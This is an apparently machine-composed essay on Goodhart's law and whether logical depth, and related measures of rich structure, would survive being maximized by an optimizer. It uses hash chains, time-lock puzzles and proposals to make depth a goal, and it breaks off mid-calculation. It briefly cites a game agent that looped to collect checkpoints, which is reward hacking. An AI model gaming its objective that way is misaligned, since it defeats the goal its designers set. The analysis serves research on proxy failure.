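# Goodhart's Law and Formal Measures of Rich or Interesting Structure

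## The question and the concepts it needs

Goodhart's law is the observation that once a measure becomes a target, it stops tracking what people chose it to measure. The law comes from economics, but it applies to any formula that somebody might try to maximize. Since the 1980s, computer scientists and physicists have proposed a number of formulas for what makes an object rich, organized or interesting. They meant most of these formulas, or criteria, to describe things that already exist, for instance to say in what sense a living cell is more organized than a crystal. But someone could also give such a criterion to an optimizer, meaning any process, human or machine, that searches for the object or action scoring highest on a given formula. It is an open question whether the highest-scoring objects would be worth having, and whether any criterion would still track what it was meant to measure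 when used this way.

The search for these formulas began with the problem that neither order nor randomness makes a string interesting. A string of a million zeros is perfectly ordered and a record of a million coin tosses has no order at all, yet both are dull. A measure of order ranks the zeros highest and a measure of randomness ranks the tosses highest, so neither picks out a novel or a genome. Looking for a mixture of order and randomness does not solve the problem either. In *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett (2018) gives the example of a string that alternates zeros with random bits, which is half ordered and half random but just as trivial as the other two.

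### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it and then halts. In symbols,

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program and |p| is its length. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached the idea independently in the 1960s, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2010) recount in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Claude Shannon's earlier theory measured the information in a random source, averaged over everything the source might emit. Kolmogorov thought that suitable for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to a single novel, and he wanted a quantity that belonged to the individual object. The choice of computer matters little, because any general-purpose machine can simulate any other with a fixed translation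 program, which shifts K by at most a constant.

The million zeros have a very low K because a one-line loop prints them. The coin tosses almost certainly have a K close to a million. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^k can have a program that short. The chance that a run of tosses compresses by more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million. K is highest for the strings that look least organized, which is why Bennett treats it as a measure of randomness. Ranking strings by lowest K instead would put the zeros first.

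Several repairs exist. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) groups three of them together: sophistication, which counts only the structural part of a string's description; effective complexity, which has a similar aim; and Bennett's logical depth. Logical depth has drawn the most direct attempts to tie a formula to value.

### Logical depth

Bennett defined the logical depth of a string as the running time of the fastest program that outputs it, among programs close to the shortest possible length. His reasoning applies Occam's razor. He treated the programs that output a string as rival explanations of its origin, with the shortest being the most plausible because it assumes the least. Its running time is then the number of steps in the string's most plausible history, so a deep string contains internal evidence of a long computation.

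| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Short program | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very low | A loop that prints "0" | Shallow |
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | "Print", followed by the string itself | Shallow |
| The second million digits of pi | Very low | Compute pi, discard the first million digits, print the next million | Possibly deep |

The "print" program for the tosses runs very fast and is about as short as any program that produces them, so it counts and the string is shallow. The "print" program for the digits of pi is more than three million bits long, while the program that computes them is tiny, so the "print" program does not count and only the slow one is left. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, says only that these digits may be deep. Nobody knows a program for them that is both small and fast, but nobody has proved that none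 exists. He also describes an algorithm whose output is provably deep. It simulates every computation up to a huge time limit and prints the first string that those computations are unlikely to produce, which requires an amount of time and memory he calls "utterly nonphysical".

The words "close to the shortest" took some work. Bennett went through several attempts, which *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) reprints. He began with the running time of the shortest program alone, and this turned out to be unstable. Suppose a string has a 1,000-bit program that runs for a century and a 1,001-bit program that runs for a second. A trivial change to the string or to the computer could swap which of them is shorter, and the depth would jump from a century to a second. He therefore allowed a margin, the significance level, which is the number of extra bits a program may have and still count as close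 to the shortest. In the final version he judged each program by how far that program could itself be compressed:

D_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p\*| < s },

where T(p) is the running time of p and p\* is the shortest program that outputs p. Any explanation of x that is faster than D_s(x) contains at least s bits of ad hoc assumptions. Another version of the definition reads like a significance test in statistics. Imagine feeding the computer random bits as programs and keeping only the runs that happen to output x. The string is t-deep with b bits of confidence if all but a fraction 2^−b of those runs take longer than t. With b at 20, the hypothesis that x arose quickly is about as credible as 20 tails in a row.

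Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017) proved in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* that for some strings, changing this margin (the significance level) by a single bit changes the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of the string's length. Depth is therefore better treated as a function of the significance level than as a single number, and anyone who wants to use it as a goal must first choose a level.

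Nobody can compute depth exactly either. Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* notes that one can prove a string is deep, with exponential effort, but never that it is shallow, because an undiscovered short, slow program might produce it. Anyone who uses depth in practice therefore has to replace it with an estimator, a procedure that can be computed. An optimizer then works on the estimator, whose weaknesses may be quite different from those of depth itself.

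### Why depth might track value

Bennett's 1988 paper "Logical Depth and Physical Complexity", the founding text on the subject, links depth with value. It locates the value of a message in its buried redundancy, the parts a reader could have worked out alone but only with considerable effort. A table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century contains no more information, in Kolmogorov's sense, than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating the rest from these. A record of coin tosses contains far more information but saves nobody any work, because no one wanted those particular tosses. Bennett describes a deep object as "superficially random but subtly redundant" (quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?*, 2023).

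*From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which extends Bennett's definition to systems that start out with stored knowledge, gives a similar example from chess endgames with few pieces on the board. The rules fit on a page and determine whether each position is won, drawn or lost, but working out which takes a great deal of computation.

The argument works for planetary tables and chess endgames, but it depends on the easily missed premise that someone has a use for the result. A planetary table is valuable because it saves work that somebody would otherwise have to do. Depth measures only the amount of work. Among objects that people have bothered to make and keep, the deep ones are usually useful too, but an object found by optimizing for depth need not be.

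### The slow growth law

Bennett wanted any acceptable measure of organization to obey what he called the slow growth law, under which a fast process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with low probability. He illustrated this with a flask of sterile nutrient. If one bacterium is added, the flask soon fills with bacteria, but this adds little organization because the first bacterium already had most of it. Without that bacterium, nothing so organized will appear that quickly.

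Bennett used the law to reject rival measures. One was the amount of information that distant parts of an object share, which is large in living things. He rejected it because smashing a pane of glass with a hammer also creates a great deal of shared information instantly, since each fracture surface matches its partner atom by atom. He was asking how easily a trivial process could produce a high score, which is very close to the question that arises when a measure is optimized.

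Logical depth passes this test. Suppose x is shallow, meaning that some fast program p with little redundancy outputs it, and suppose a short, fast process q turns x into y. Running p and then q is a fast way to make y, and the combined program has little more redundancy than p, so y is shallow too. If q uses random bits, it might produce a deep y, but the probability roughly halves with every extra bit of significance. The law holds only approximately, because running times differ between computers by more than a constant factor, but the error is small compared with the depths at issue.

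Copying a deep string avoids the long computation needed to make one from scratch, without breaking the slow-growth law. Bennett points out that replicating a deep string, or padding it with zeros or random digits, doesn't change its depth much. Two shallow strings can also form a deep pair. Take a deep string x and a string r of coin tosses, and combine them bit by bit using XOR to get a third string y. Both r and y look like noise and are shallow with high probability, but together they are deep, because XORing them quickly recovers x. The pair's depth comes from x, which was needed to make y.

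The law rules out quick forgery from shallow materials but allows slow forgery. Depth requires running time, whether the computation predicts eclipses or does nothing that anyone cares about. That time can't be padding. A program that counts to a trillion and then prints a zero produces a very shallow string, because the zero can be printed without the counting. The forger needs a long computation that has a short description and no shortcut to its end.

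The standard candidate for an object that is deep and worthless is a hash chain, which is made by feeding a hash function its own output many times in a row. A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a scrambled string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Running it once is quick. Changing a single letter of the input gives an output that looks unrelated to the old one. For a good cryptographic hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from an output to an input, which is why websites store hashes of passwords.

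### Goodhart's law and its mechanisms

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the law to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart on monetary policy. Keith Hoskin reworded it, and Marilyn Strathern popularized it in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In a much-cited example from machine learning, an agent playing the boat-racing video game CoastRunners earned reward for hitting checkpoints, and it learned to circle endlessly collecting them instead of finishing the race.

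A degenerate maximizer is an object, like that boat's endless loop, that scores at or near the top of a criterion but lacks what the criterion was meant to capture. For a measure of richness, it would be a string with an enormous score that nobody would mind losing.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe four mechanisms behind the law, which tend to appear at rising levels of optimization:

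- **Regressional.** The measure is only imperfectly correlated with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a decent team, but a less able one than their heights would suggest.
- **Causal.** The measure and the goal go together without the measure producing the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
- **Extremal.** Strong selection reaches objects unlike any of those on which people observed the correlation.
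- **Adversarial.** Something in the system manipulates the measure on purpose.

The extremal mechanism matters most for formal measures of richness. It may produce no visible sign of a problem while selection is weak. People have judged logical depth against fossils, genomes and the digits of pi, but the highest-scoring strings a computer could build may resemble none of these.

### Three questions about a measure

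People who argue about these measures often conflate three questions, although a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The first is whether the measure describes existing objects well. The second is whether it remains a good measure under mild selection, when someone uses it to choose among objects that arose for other reasons. The third is whether it remains a good measure under unrestricted maximization, when an optimizer may build any object.

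Logical depth usually works well as a description of interesting structure, but it had exceptions even before anyone optimized for it. It correctly gives low scores to the zeros and the coin tosses, and to old rocks if a computer could simulate their long, uneventful past quickly. But Bennett once told an audience about a beer-can pull-tab he had found outside his hotel. He called it "trivial and worthless", then argued that it was very deep because it was so implausible except as a product of evolution and civilization. When asked to compare it with the Alhambra, he said the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much". In *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) considered depth as a measure of good, raised the problem that a nuclear weapon is complex without being good, and suggested averaging over its consequences.

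The quantilizer, which *Embedded Agency* takes from earlier work by Jessica Taylor, is a precise form of mild selection. It takes candidates from a trusted source, keeps the top-scoring fraction f, and picks one of those at random. If the measure overstates the goal by at most c on average across the source, the expected overstatement for the pick is at most c/f, which is reached when all the overstatement falls within the top fraction. An editor who picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of submissions therefore risks an expected overstatement up to 100 times the average for all submissions. The guarantee depends entirely on the trusted source, and it weakens as f shrinks. A measure can do very well here even if the strings that score highest on it are worthless ones such as hash chains, because authors seldom submit them.

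A measure's success under mild selection does not show how much stronger the selection can safely become. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which the measure fails. Doing so would require knowing how the gap between measure and goal behaves at the extremes, which would require a formula for the goal itself. If we had such a formula for richness, we would not need a proxy.

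Majka and El-Mhamdi give a usable standard for unrestricted maximization. They track the expected value of the goal among objects that score above some threshold, and ask what happens to it as the threshold rises towards its limit. There are four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the score stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation between score and goal falls to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. A criterion passes if it produces either of the first two outcomes. It need not rank the top-scoring objects correctly among themselves, as long as they are rich.

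This standard assumes some probability distribution over objects, but an optimizer that constructs strings to meet a criterion need not follow that distribution. For such an optimizer, a more direct test is to look for degenerate maximizers. A criterion can fail even if some rich objects get the top score. If a worthless string ties with a great novel, the formula gives no reason to prefer the novel, and the worthless string will usually be much easier to make. The criterion must therefore score rich objects clearly above every worthless one the optimizer can produce.

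To show that a measure fails, a critic must exhibit a high-scoring string and also show that the string is worthless. No formula settles whether it is worthless. A defender can accept the score and still argue that a very long computation with no shortcut is worth something.

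## Constructed objects: hash chains and logical depth

A hash chain can produce deep or shallow strings, depending on how much of its output a string contains. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic hash function whose outputs, called digests, are 256 bits long. Applying it a trillion (10^12) times, starting from the number 1, takes about 28 hours at ten million hashes a second, a plausible rate for one processor core. Nobody has any use for the final digest. Hashing takes up nearly all of the running time, so it is convenient to measure depth here in hashes.

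### From one digest to 4,000 chains

The final digest is shallow by itself. A program that runs the chain must contain a loop, the number of repetitions, and SHA-256, which takes far more than 256 bits to write in an ordinary programming language. A program that prints the digest verbatim needs only the 256 bits and a print instruction, so it is shorter and much faster. The digest is therefore no evidence that a day of hashing took place. Other very short strings have the same problem. When someone asked Bennett after a talk how long a message must be for depth to be well defined, he answered "typically a few thousand bits", roughly the amount of code one simple computer needs to simulate another.

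The program that runs the chain is not deep either. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* Bennett calls such an object "ambitious". It sets off a long computation when run, but it contains no evidence that the computation took place.

A forger who wants a deep object therefore needs a longer one. The simplest method is to stretch the digest by appending 1, 2, 3 and so on to it, hashing each combination, and joining the results until they fill a million bits, which takes 3,907 extra hashes. The print program is now about a million bits long, while a program that runs the chain and then stretches the result is only a few thousand bits long, so the print program no longer counts at ordinary significance levels. But another program could store the digest and do only the stretching. It skips the chain, yet is only about 250 bits longer than the shortest program, because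 it adds 256 bits for the digest and drops the few bits that described the loop. The stretched string therefore has a depth of 10^12 hashes at a significance level of 100 bits, but only about 4,000 hashes at 300 bits.

Statistically, 250 bits is overwhelming evidence, equivalent to 250 tails in a row. A judge who set the significance level at 20 or even 100 bits would give the stretched digest full credit for the trillion hashes. But 250 bits is very little beside a million-bit string, and making the chain longer does not increase that number. A judge could exclude every stretched SHA-256 digest by setting the level at 1,000 bits, but the forger could get around this by switching to a hash function with long enough digests.

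Running many chains removes this weakness. Suppose the forger runs 4,000 separate chains, starting from the numbers 1 to 4,000, each for 10^12 steps, and outputs every final digest. The result is a string of 4,000 × 256 = 1,024,000 bits that took 4 × 10^15 hashes to make. The program is still only a few thousand bits long, because it needs just one more loop. A faster program can store some of the digests, but each one adds 256 bits and saves only its own chain. With s extra bits to spend, the depth is therefore about

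D_s ≈ (4,000 − s/256) × 10^12 hashes.

Storing 2,000 digests costs 512,000 extra bits and saves only half the work. This object is deep at high significance.

| Significance level | One digest | Stretched digest | 4,000 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | Almost none | 10^12 hashes | 4 × 10^15 hashes |
| 1,000 bits | Almost none | About 4,000 hashes | About 3.997 × 10^15 hashes |
| 100,000 bits | Almost none | About 3,500 hashes | About 3.6 × 10^15 hashes |
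| 512,000 bits | Almost none | About 1,900 hashes | About 2 × 10^15 hashes |

Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, note that a string becomes shallow once the significance level reaches its length minus its Kolmogorov complexity, because the print program then counts. For the 4,000 digests, this happens at roughly 1,020,000 bits, close to the maximum for any string of their length.

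Two chains could in principle reach the same value, after which they would continue identically and the second would take no extra computation. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the chance of any such collision among 4 × 10^15 values is below one in 2^150.

The figures also assume a serial machine. With 4,000 processors, the chains can run side by side, so the object's depth drops to that of a single chain, 10^12 hashes. But storing digests now hardly saves any time, because a program that stores 3,999 of them must still compute the last chain. Halving the time would require storing the midpoint of every chain, which takes as many bits as storing all 4,000 final digests. Bennett left open whether to define depth on a serial machine or a moderately parallel one, but the forger's object is deep under either definition.

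### The assumption that hashing has no shortcut

The calculation assumes that iterated hashing has no shortcut, which nobody has proved. More precisely, it assumes that no program with r bits of stored data can produce the 4,000 digests in much less than (4,000 − r/256) × 10^12 hashes. The definition of depth covers every possible program, so if a short, fast one exists, the digests are shallow even if nobody ever finds it.

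This is stronger than the usual security requirements for a hash function, because a function that is hard to invert can still be easy to iterate many steps at once.

The main reason to believe the assumption comes from an idealized case in which SHA-256 is a huge table of random entries. Nobody could then know the millionth value in a chain before looking up the one before it, except by a guess with a 1 in 2^256 chance of being right. The chain would therefore need all its look-ups, one after another. This proof does not carry over to the real SHA-256, which is not a random table. The forger could not use a random table instead, because it has no short description and the program that runs the chain would be astronomically long. The remaining evidence is that nobody has published a substantially faster way to run the chain.

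Bennett argued early on that if cryptographically strong pseudorandom functions exist, a process can produce deep objects in time polynomial in their depth, with memory that grows only as a power of the depth's logarithm. Such a function is a short procedure whose outputs no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Bennett welcomed this result because it suggested that ordinary physical processes could generate depth, but the same method also helps anyone who wants to forge it. Making the 4,000 digests takes about as many steps as they have depth, and the computer needs to remember little more than the current digest and two counters.

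A shortcut might exist because the chain needs so little memory. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE is the class it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A chain of n-bit digests can run for up to 2^n steps in memory proportional to n, so finding a given bit of the digest after T steps is a PSPACE problem. If P equalled PSPACE, one fixed program could find that bit in polynomial time without running the chain. If the polynomial were n³, for example, each bit of a 256-bit digest would take about 17 million steps, however long the chain. Because the program's length would be fixed, it would count at modest significance levels, and very long chains would become shallow. But the polynomial might be so large that the program would save no time at 256 bits.

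Most complexity theorists think P and PSPACE differ, and nobody had proved them equal as of November 2026. Such a proof would have settled P versus NP, because every NP problem is also in PSPACE. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that P versus NP was still unsolved that month.

The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not itself supply a shortcut for computing a hash chain. The hypothesis was that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in its number of variables n. The refutation speeds up a search through possible solutions, which a hash chain does not involve. The new running time is also still far from polynomial; Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives it as 2^O(n log log n/√log n) times a polynomial. The refutation has no practical effect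 either, because OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

If the assumption failed only for SHA-256, the forger could use another function. Only a shortcut for iterated functions in general would rule out such forgeries, and it would make much more than hash chains shallow, because running any computer amounts to iterating the function that takes the machine from its present state to the next. Bennett points out that if P equals PSPACE, a fast algorithm could predict the outcome of every exponentially long physical process that takes place in a bounded space. Fossils and genomes, the objects that made depth attractive, might then be shallow too.

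### A deep string that needs no assumption

Bennett's algorithm uses a diagonal argument to produce provably deep strings without assuming anything about hash functions. Given a length N and a time limit T, it runs every program shorter than N bits for T steps and records what each one prints. There are fewer than 2^N such programs but exactly 2^N strings of N bits, so at least one N-bit string is missing from the list. The algorithm prints the first missing string in alphabetical order.

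Any program that prints this string within T steps must be at least N bits long, since all the shorter ones failed. But the recipe needs only a few thousand bits of code plus the values of N and T, which take few bits if they are round numbers. So when N is large, nearly all of a fast program's length consists of ad hoc assumptions. Bennett's version adds up the probabilities of all fast programs, including long ones, and sets the time limit at 2^N. He shows that the string is 2^N-deep with about N/2 − log N − c bits of confidence, where c is the length of the recipe. With N at 10,000 and c at 2,000, that is nearly 3,000 bits.

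The work grows exponentially with N, because the method has to run about 2^N programs. N cannot be small, because the argument requires it to exceed the length of the recipe. At N = 5,000 there are more than 10^1,500 programs, and each may run for the full T steps. The forger with 4,000 chains does about one hash of work for each hash of depth. Guaranteeing the same depth with the diagonal method would take more than 10^1,500 times as much work.

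Nobody knows how to get the same guarantee with modest computing resources. Bennett notes that, while the question of whether P = PSPACE remains open, no one can exhibit a system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses. Still, the diagonal string shows that some deep strings have no merit beyond the fact that short, fast programs fail to print them. This would remain true even if every hash function had a shortcut.

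### The LCS35 time-lock puzzle

People have carried out computations of this kind on purpose. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted a way to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a chosen amount of time had passed. An ordinary code with a short key would not do, because an attacker with a thousand computers could search for the key a thousand times faster. They needed a computation whose steps had to happen one after another, and they proposed repeated squaring. The puzzle gives a number a, a large number n that is the product of two secret primes p and q, and a count t. The solver has to find

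b = a^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when a^(2^t) is divided by n. This means squaring a, taking the remainder, squaring that, and repeating t times. The answer then unlocks the message.

In April 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this type for the 35th anniversary of the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), intending it to last 35 years. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* puts the number of squarings at roughly 80 trillion. The only known way to avoid them is to factor n. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the answer on an ordinary desktop processor on 15 April 2019. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives the computing time as three years and three months, or about 780,000 squarings a second. A second team, Cryptophage, finished on 10 May after two months, using a programmable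 chip and a new squaring algorithm. The puzzle was solved 15 years early because squaring had become much faster than Rivest had predicted.

Someone who knows the factors can skip almost all of the work. Euler's theorem says that a^φ(n) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, where φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1), provided that a and n share no factor. Adding or subtracting multiples of φ(n) in the exponent therefore changes nothing. The enormous exponent 2^t can be replaced by its remainder

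e = 2^t mod φ(n),

and a^e mod n gives the same answer. A small example shows how much this saves. Let n = 77, a = 2 and t = 100. The direct method takes 100 squarings. But 77 is 7 × 11, so φ(77) = 6 × 10 = 60, and 2^100 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60. The answer is therefore 2^16 = 65,536, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 77. In a full-sized puzzle, a few thousand multiplications replace 80 trillion squarings.

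Solvers of a 2019 hacking contest used this method. The organizers had copied Rivest's puzzle but chosen a modulus that contestants could factor. As goulov and ice describe in *Time Capsule*, they factored it, applied Euler's theorem and got the answer without the long wait. The contest recorded 120 solves.

Despite the years of work, the pair consisting of Rivest's n and the answer to his puzzle is logically shallow. Since n is the product of two random primes, p and q, writing down the primes takes about as many bits as writing down n. A program that contains the primes is therefore about as short as one that contains n, and it finishes almost at once. Here depth correctly reflects how the object arose. Rivest made the puzzle knowing the factors, so he could compute the answer quickly and use it to hide his message, while anyone without the factors had to do the squarings.

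The puzzle also shows how the no-shortcut assumption could fail. If 4,000 squaring chains all used the same modulus, and that modulus had a short description but factors that were hard to find, a program could store the factors in at most a couple of thousand extra bits and use them to compute every chain quickly. At significance levels above that number of bits, the object would be shallow. Nobody knows of a comparable secret for SHA-256, but the 4,000 digests are deep only if none exists.

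### Repairs to depth

One way to change the formula so that hash chains score less well is to divide depth by length. An optimizer could then no longer score well merely by adding more chains, but it could still do so by making each chain longer. The 4,000 digests have a depth of about 3.9 billion hashes per bit. If the forger runs every chain ten times as long, this figure rises tenfold while the string stays the same length, so the score has no practical limit. The division also penalizes harmless repetition. Bennett's flask of bacteria would score far less per bit than the single bacterium that seeded it. Bennett considered it an advantage that depth has no maximum for an object of a given size, since a microscopic fossil can be evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution.

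Another option is to measure depth in bits instead of steps. Antunes, Costa and colleagues (2007), in *Computational Depth of Infinite Strings Revisited*, discuss a variant called computational depth. It fixes a time limit t and takes the difference

K^t(x) − K(x),

where K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Running a chain for longer no longer raises the score once it exceeds the time limit. The stretched digest does badly here, with a score of only about 250 bits. But if the limit is too short for even one chain to finish, the 4,000 digests have a K^t of about 1,024,000 bits and a K of a few thousand, which gives a score of about 1,020,000 bits. Hardly any string of the same length could score higher. English prose of that length would score less than half as much, because ordinary compression programs quickly shrink it to well under half its size.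 Under this version of depth, the digests come close to the maximum possible score.

A measure of depth per joule would reward objects that required a long computation but little energy. Manufacturers already sell chips that do nothing but hash, and each improvement in these chips would raise the score of the next set of digests without making them more interesting. An optimizer could do even better by copying a deep object it already had, because copying preserves depth and takes almost no energy. The energy used also depends on an object's history, which may not be evident from the object itself. Bennett made a similar point about thermodynamic depth, a rival measure based on that history. An igneous rock would score highly on it because its formation dissipated a lot of energy, even though its logical depth is small.

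Capping the score is a better option because it would limit the waste. If depth beyond some limit added nothing to the score, an optimizer would have no reason to spend all its resources on ever longer chains. But the measure still would not track value, since a forger could run a hash chain just long enough to reach the cap and tie with the best objects. Hashing could reach any cap that a novel could reach, and with little computation. Penalizing objects that are too deep, so that the best score lies in some middle range, would not make forgery harder, because a hash chain can stop at exactly the required number of steps.

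Judges could also ban known hash functions, but the forger could then change a constant in SHA-256, iterate a cipher, or use the repeated squaring from the time-lock puzzles. No list could cover every function that takes a long time to iterate. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because the output of a good hash function looks random to anyone who does not know how it was produced.

The forger can disguise the digests to get past a stricter rule that excludes everything that looks random. Suppose the forger writes 16 stock sentences and uses each successive group of four bits to choose one of them. The 1,024,000 bits become a text of 256,000 grammatical sentences with no overall meaning. A quick program can turn the text back into the digests, so by the slow growth law the text must be about as deep as they are. The rule would admit this text but exclude the digits of pi and efficiently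 compressed copies of good books.

Judges also cannot ban all pseudorandomness, because the ban could exclude living things along with hash chains. Bennett imagines a version of the earth's history in which deterministic pseudorandom choices replace every chance event. Its living things would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as ours.

### Work that was needed and work that was wanted

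Another repair would be to require that a deep object also be what Bennett calls "wise", meaning that short programs can quickly produce many other deep objects from it and that these form an "interesting" family. His examples include a table of solutions to an NP-complete problem. But short programs can also quickly produce many other deep objects from the 4,000 digests, such as the same digests in reverse order or the text made from stock sentences. Only the requirement that the family be "interesting" excludes this one, and Bennett gives no formula for "interesting".

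In *Recursive Computational Depth*, Lathrop and Lutz study a formal definition of usefulness for infinite sequences of bits. A sequence is "weakly useful" if a computer that can look up its bits can compute a non-negligible share of all computable sequences within one fixed time limit. Lathrop and Lutz had earlier proved, with David Juedes, that every weakly useful sequence is strongly deep, which means roughly that the depth of its opening segments outgrows every computable time limit. *Recursive Computational Depth* shows that some strongly deep sequences are not weakly useful.

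This definition would exclude an endless sequence of hash digests, because a program can compute it and Bennett proved that no computable sequence is strongly deep. But it would also exclude every other endless sequence that a program could generate, however valuable, so an optimizer could not use it to distinguish a good computable sequence from a worthless one.

The time-lock puzzle is a more practical comparison. Its answer is shallow, but people wanted it because it revealed a birthday message to the laboratory, and solving the puzzle was the agreed signal to open a time capsule of artifacts from the history of computing. The value came from the arrangement Rivest made in 1999. If Fabrot had spent the same three years squaring numbers with a modulus of his own choosing, he would have had no message to read or capsule to open.

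The 4,000 digests are the reverse case. If hashing has no shortcut, their depth guarantees only that they took a very long computation to produce. Whether that computation was worth doing depends on whether anyone had a use for the digests.

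## Two proposals to make logical depth a goal, and the attacks on them

Two proposals make logical depth a goal, even though an object's depth is no sign that anybody wanted the computation behind it. One is a theory of ethics that treats depth as the source of value. The other is a pair of formulas that a user of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, drafted in 2014 for an all-powerful machine to maximize.

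### Depth as intrinsic value

Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, look for an ethics that humans, robots and extraterrestrials could all adopt. They observe that people want to keep things that took a long time to make and have many finely adjusted parts, such as living beings, symphonies and scientific theories. They attribute the value of these things to the long computation behind them, which logical depth measures. They reject measures based on energy because an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy to make but is simple. They also don't base their ethics on happiness, because pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive and so serve to preserve complexity.

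Their ethics has three imperatives. The first is to preserve existing depth, which gives special weight to endangered species and the last copy of a book. The second is to add to it. The third is to promote it recursively, by doing anything that helps with the other two. A mathematician who proves a theorem adds depth directly. Publishing the theorem makes its loss less likely, and funding a library or supporting a government that builds libraries does so indirectly. The third imperative also justifies installing a library's security system, which has little depth of its own.

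Vidal and Delahaye define depth as the running time of the shortest program alone, the version that Bennett had abandoned as unstable. How to add depth up matters more. They divide the universe into components, which could be people, countries or galaxies, and list five quantities that someone might maximize. For each one, an optimizer has a cheap way to raise the score:

| Rule | What it maximizes | A cheap way to raise it |
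|---|---|---|
| Global | The depth of everything taken together | Run a longer hash chain anywhere |
| Additive | The sum of the components' depths | Copy one deep string into every component |
| Egalitarian | The depth of the shallowest component | Copy one deep string into every component |
| Elitist | The depth of the deepest component | Run a longer hash chain in one component |
| Nashian | The product of the components' depths | Copy one deep string into every component |

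Vidal and Delahaye do not choose between the five rules, and they point out that an ethics of happiness has to make the same choice. But the choice affects how well the slow growth law protects the score, because a fast process can still copy a deep string. Vidal and Delahaye note that a second copy of a book adds almost nothing to the global total but counts in full under the additive rule. Copying can therefore raise the sum, and it can also raise the minimum and the product. It does little to raise the score under the global and elitist rules, but hashing can still raise it.

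### The objections they answer

Vidal and Delahaye answer about a dozen objections, some of them practical. One is that nobody can compute depth exactly. They hope for useful approximations, as with Kolmogorov complexity. Another is that it is unclear whether a person's computational history begins at birth or at the origin of life. They reply that energy-based theories face the same problem.

They also answer moral objections. They would compare a dictatorship with a democracy of equal complexity by how much complexity each is likely to produce in future, and they expect the democracy to produce more. They regard a murderer as a complex organism too, but one who has destroyed another and endangers society. They would rather restrain the murderer than execute him, because an execution also destroys complexity. They admit that applying their principle strictly would seem to value a genius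 above an average person, and they fall back on equal rights as the arrangement most compatible with democracy and social efficiency.

None of these objections concerns pointless computation. Vidal and Delahaye come closest when they say that the most important scientific theories are those that required the most effort, by which they mean "a well-formed and well-informed effort". That condition would exclude a hash chain, but it isn't part of the definition of logical depth, so somebody has to judge separately which efforts were well informed.

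Their advice on deleting data has the same gap. They would delete tables of prime numbers because computers can now regenerate them quickly. They hold that an object is worth more the harder it is to rebuild. An archivist who followed this advice would keep the 4,000 digests, because regenerating them would take one processor core more than 12 years.

Szabo had already identified the problem in a much older essay, *Measuring Complexity* (1994), which argues that depth objectively measures cost. Deep objects tend to be valuable because something that evolution or a designer worked out for one purpose is often useful for another, but there are plenty of exceptions. The last California condor would cost far more to replace than the billionth cow, yet the cow is more useful to anyone who needs a meal or a jacket. Szabo compares calling something valuable because it is expensive to the mistake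 in Marx's labor theory of value.

Vidal and Delahaye reply to a related objection about market prices by saying that prices depend on rarity and taste and often diverge from ethical value. This does not answer Szabo, because he contrasts what an object took to make with what it is good for, whatever its price.

### The depth of the Bitcoin ledger

Vidal and Delahaye cite Bitcoin as a practical case that links depth with intrinsic value. They say that its blockchain, the public ledger of all Bitcoin payments, has great logical depth and that this makes it nearly impossible to falsify. They give no figure for the depth, but one can estimate it.

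The ledger grows by one block of payments at a time. To add a block, a computer known as a miner must find a number, the nonce, that gives the block a hash below a certain target. The only known method is to try one nonce after another. Every 2,016 blocks the network resets the target so that a block takes ten minutes on average, however many machines are mining. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives the difficulty since 27 November 2026 as 145.09 trillion. A difficulty of 1 means about 2^32 hashes per block, so a block now takes about

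145.09 × 10^12 × 2^32 ≈ 6.2 × 10^23 ≈ 2^79 hashes.

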